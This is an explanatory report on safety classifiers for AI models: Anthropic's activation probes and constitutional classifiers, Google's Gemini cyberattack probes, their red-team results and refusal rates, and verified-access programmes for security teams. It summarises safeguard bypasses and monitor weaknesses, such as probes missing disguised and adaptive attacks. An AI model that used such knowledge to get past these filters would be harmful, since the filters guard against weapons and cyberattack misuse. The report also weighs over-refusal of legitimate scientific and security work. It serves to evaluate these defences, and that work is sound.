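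The latest version reduces the cost by using a probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activity instead of its words. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, at every step. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability of harm:

probability of harm = σ(*w*·*x* + *b*)

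Here *x* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant. The function σ converts any total into a number between 0 and 1. The system averages scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger a block.

A probe needs little computation because it reuses activations the model has already computed. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe therefore checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones, about 5.5%, to a larger classifier. The final decision combines both scores in nearly equal parts, which works better than using either alone because the probe and the larger classifier tend to make different mistakes.

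### What the new version improved

| Measure | First version | Latest version | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Stopped 95% of attacks that would otherwise have succeeded | One serious failure in about 198,000 attempts | Tests |
| Refusals | 0.38% | 0.05% | Real traffic |
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% | Estimates for running the model |

Most of these figures come from Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*. The protection figures use different units. The first version cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%, which is where the 95% comes from. For the latest version, Cunningham and colleagues counted serious failures, meaning attacks that got detailed harmful answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons.

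When tested on about 7,000 old attack attempts, a probe by itself let roughly 1.4% succeed, which is the closest thing to an attack success rate for the new technology. This is lower than 4.4%, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the two tests used different attacks, and the people who wrote the old ones were not trying to defeat the probe.

Cunningham and colleagues also had people test their own copy of the older design in the same way. It had 13 serious failures in 695,000 attempts, almost four times the rate of the latest version. But the latest version had only one failure, which is very little evidence, and a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in seven even if the two systems were equally good. Pooling the latest version with two intermediate designs gives 8 failures in about 993,000 attempts. The gap between that rate and the older design's would appear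 by chance only about one time in twenty. The new approach is therefore probably safer, but by an uncertain amount.

No tester found a method that got the latest version to answer all eight questions in detail. Testers in the paid programme also found no such method for an intermediate design, but experts outside the programme found one, using automated tools and substantial effort. The same could happen to the latest version.

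Attackers who get past the filters may also receive worse help. Two attack methods that could evade the older filters cut a model's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74%, one to 49% and the other to 32%. That gap suggests that other methods could reduce accuracy less.

The evidence on refusals is better because it comes from a month of real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the new system running alongside. The latest version would refuse about 500 requests in a million, compared with 3,800 for the first. Some of those 500 may be real attacks, so the number of wrongful refusals could be lower. But most of the improvement came before the new design, since the researchers' copy of the older system already refused only 730 in a million.

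The average also doesn't show how unevenly refusals are spread across users. Someone planning a holiday will almost never trigger these filters, while a microbiologist may trigger them often. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the larger classifiers did.

Such tests don't cover periods when the classifiers are off. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company's risk report had disclosed the 11-month lapse. That doesn't mean any contractor misused the model, but the classifiers could not have stopped one who tried.

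The other event concerned a bypass that had led the US government to place export controls on two Anthropic models. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocked that method "in over 99% of cases". This is a good result against a known method, but it gives little evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one.

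### Google's probes for cyberattacks

Google also uses probes on its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain that the main obstacle they had to overcome was long prompts. A simple probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so one harmful request among hundreds of thousands of words of ordinary code barely changes the average.

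The researchers' preferred probe instead calculates a weighted average for every run of ten tokens and uses the highest. The table compares it with the simple probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that reads and judges each prompt.

| Test | Simple probe | Preferred probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attack requests caught | 86% | 91% | 91% |
| Attacks in very long prompts caught | 1% | 97% | 94% |
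| Attacks over several messages caught | 37% | 74% | 86% |
| Known bypass methods caught | 30% | 98% | 91% |
| Attacks disguised by an AI model caught | 52% | 58% | 79% |
| Ordinary coding requests wrongly flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations wrongly flagged | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |

The preferred probe performs much better than the simple one and costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model, but it still misses more than 40% of the disguised attacks. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

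The probe and Gemini worked better together. The probe's classification was final when its confidence was high, and Gemini classified only the uncertain cases. This combination made fewer errors than Gemini alone, although the margin of error was wide, and it cost about one-fiftieth as much.

All these figures come from test sets, some of them artificial, so they aren't rates for Gemini's users. They also can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 0.05%, because Anthropic measured ordinary traffic on all subjects and was looking mainly for content about weapons of mass destruction. Google's task is harder because a request to attack a program can look almost identical to a request to test it.

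Security professionals are therefore the most affected. The preferred probe wrongly flagged about one in 15 harmless security questions and more than one in nine harmless security conversations. Google accepted this deliberately, and when setting the threshold, the researchers counted a false alarm on an ordinary request as 25 times worse than one on a harmless security question. That weighting is reasonable for a product with a general audience, provided that security professionals have another way to get help.

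### Who gets access to the blocked skills

Anthropic offers such a route. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that Anthropic's generally available models "block most cyber work" and that the company is still trying to reduce false positives for people writing secure software. Much of the honest security work that gets blocked doesn't count as over-refusal, because Anthropic's policy is to block it.

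Since October 6, 2026, people and organisations have been able to apply for one of three levels of access. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) describes who qualifies.

| Level | What it allows | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software | Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers, researchers who have reported flaws before |
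| Red Team | Also authorised attempts to break into systems | Organisations only |
| Specialized | The fewest restrictions, for testing systems such as power grids and flight systems | A small group of authorised organisations, vetted jointly with the US government |

All three levels include Claude Mythos 5.1, from Anthropic's most capable family of models for cybersecurity. In return, members accept closer monitoring, according to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Monitoring may catch abuse that vetting missed, but it may also deter firms that have promised their clients confidentiality.

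The rules also exclude some honest people. A self-employed tester can't apply for the Red Team level, however skilled, and a student who has never reported a flaw may not qualify as a researcher at the Defense level. Blanco (2026) explains in *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso* that applicants have to show who they are and what work they do. That is easier for a bank's security department than for a volunteer who maintains a small piece of widely used software.

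Waiting for approval also makes it harder for organisations to find flaws in their software. For about six months before October, Mythos was available mainly to partners in Project Glasswing, a scheme for organisations that secure critical software. Between April and July those partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws, or roughly 1,000 a day. A hospital or software company outside the scheme had to search with weaker or more restricted models, and any flaw it missed remained open to attackers. The harm to each excluded organisation is unknown, since it depends on how many serious flaws its systems contained and whether anyone else found them first.

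### Can verified access serve defenders?

Moonshot argues that open access to capable models helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. The general point is correct, because defenders and attackers look for the same flaws in the same way, so a model that can't find them is less useful to both.

This is a stronger objection to removing the skill than to filtering it. Anthropic can relax a classifier for a verified hospital within minutes, but nobody can quickly restore a skill that a model never learned. A developer could avoid this problem by keeping two versions. Moonshot, for example, could publish the weaker K3.1 Pro and keep the version that solved 90.5% of the tasks on its own servers, where verified defenders could use it. Defenders who must keep their code on their own machines would still have to use the weaker version.

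Glasswing's real-world use is the best evidence that verified access can work. Its partners found 129,000 flaws, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found 5,500 more by October. Reviewers had rated more than 33,000 of the flaws as critical or high in severity. The partners' total comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic believes the true figure is at least five times higher.

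After a flaw is found, someone still has to confirm it, write a fix and persuade users to install it. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, and said that defenders of infrastructure and open-source software were severely short of resources. No published data show how many attacks the scheme prevented or whether any member misused it.

Anthropic is responding to the shortage partly with a free service that uses its strongest models to scan open-source projects for flaws. This is a useful alternative to verification because projects receive the results without getting unrestricted access to the model. It could help the volunteers who are least able to complete an application, as long as they have time to act on the findings.

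Verified access is riskier for biology than for cybersecurity. A security team that finds a flaw can repair the software, which makes knowledge of the flaw much less useful to attackers. A researcher who learns how to make a virus more dangerous has no equivalent repair. One dishonest person with access could also do far more harm in biology. A provider would therefore need to check biologists more strictly and give each of them less access, such as help with one approved project instead of the whole subject.

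Open models limit how long any of these schemes can give defenders an advantage. In July, AISI estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyberattacks. Anthropic introduced Mythos 5 in June, and by November anyone could download a model that AISI found comparable. A security team that waited two months for approval would have lost a large part of that head start.
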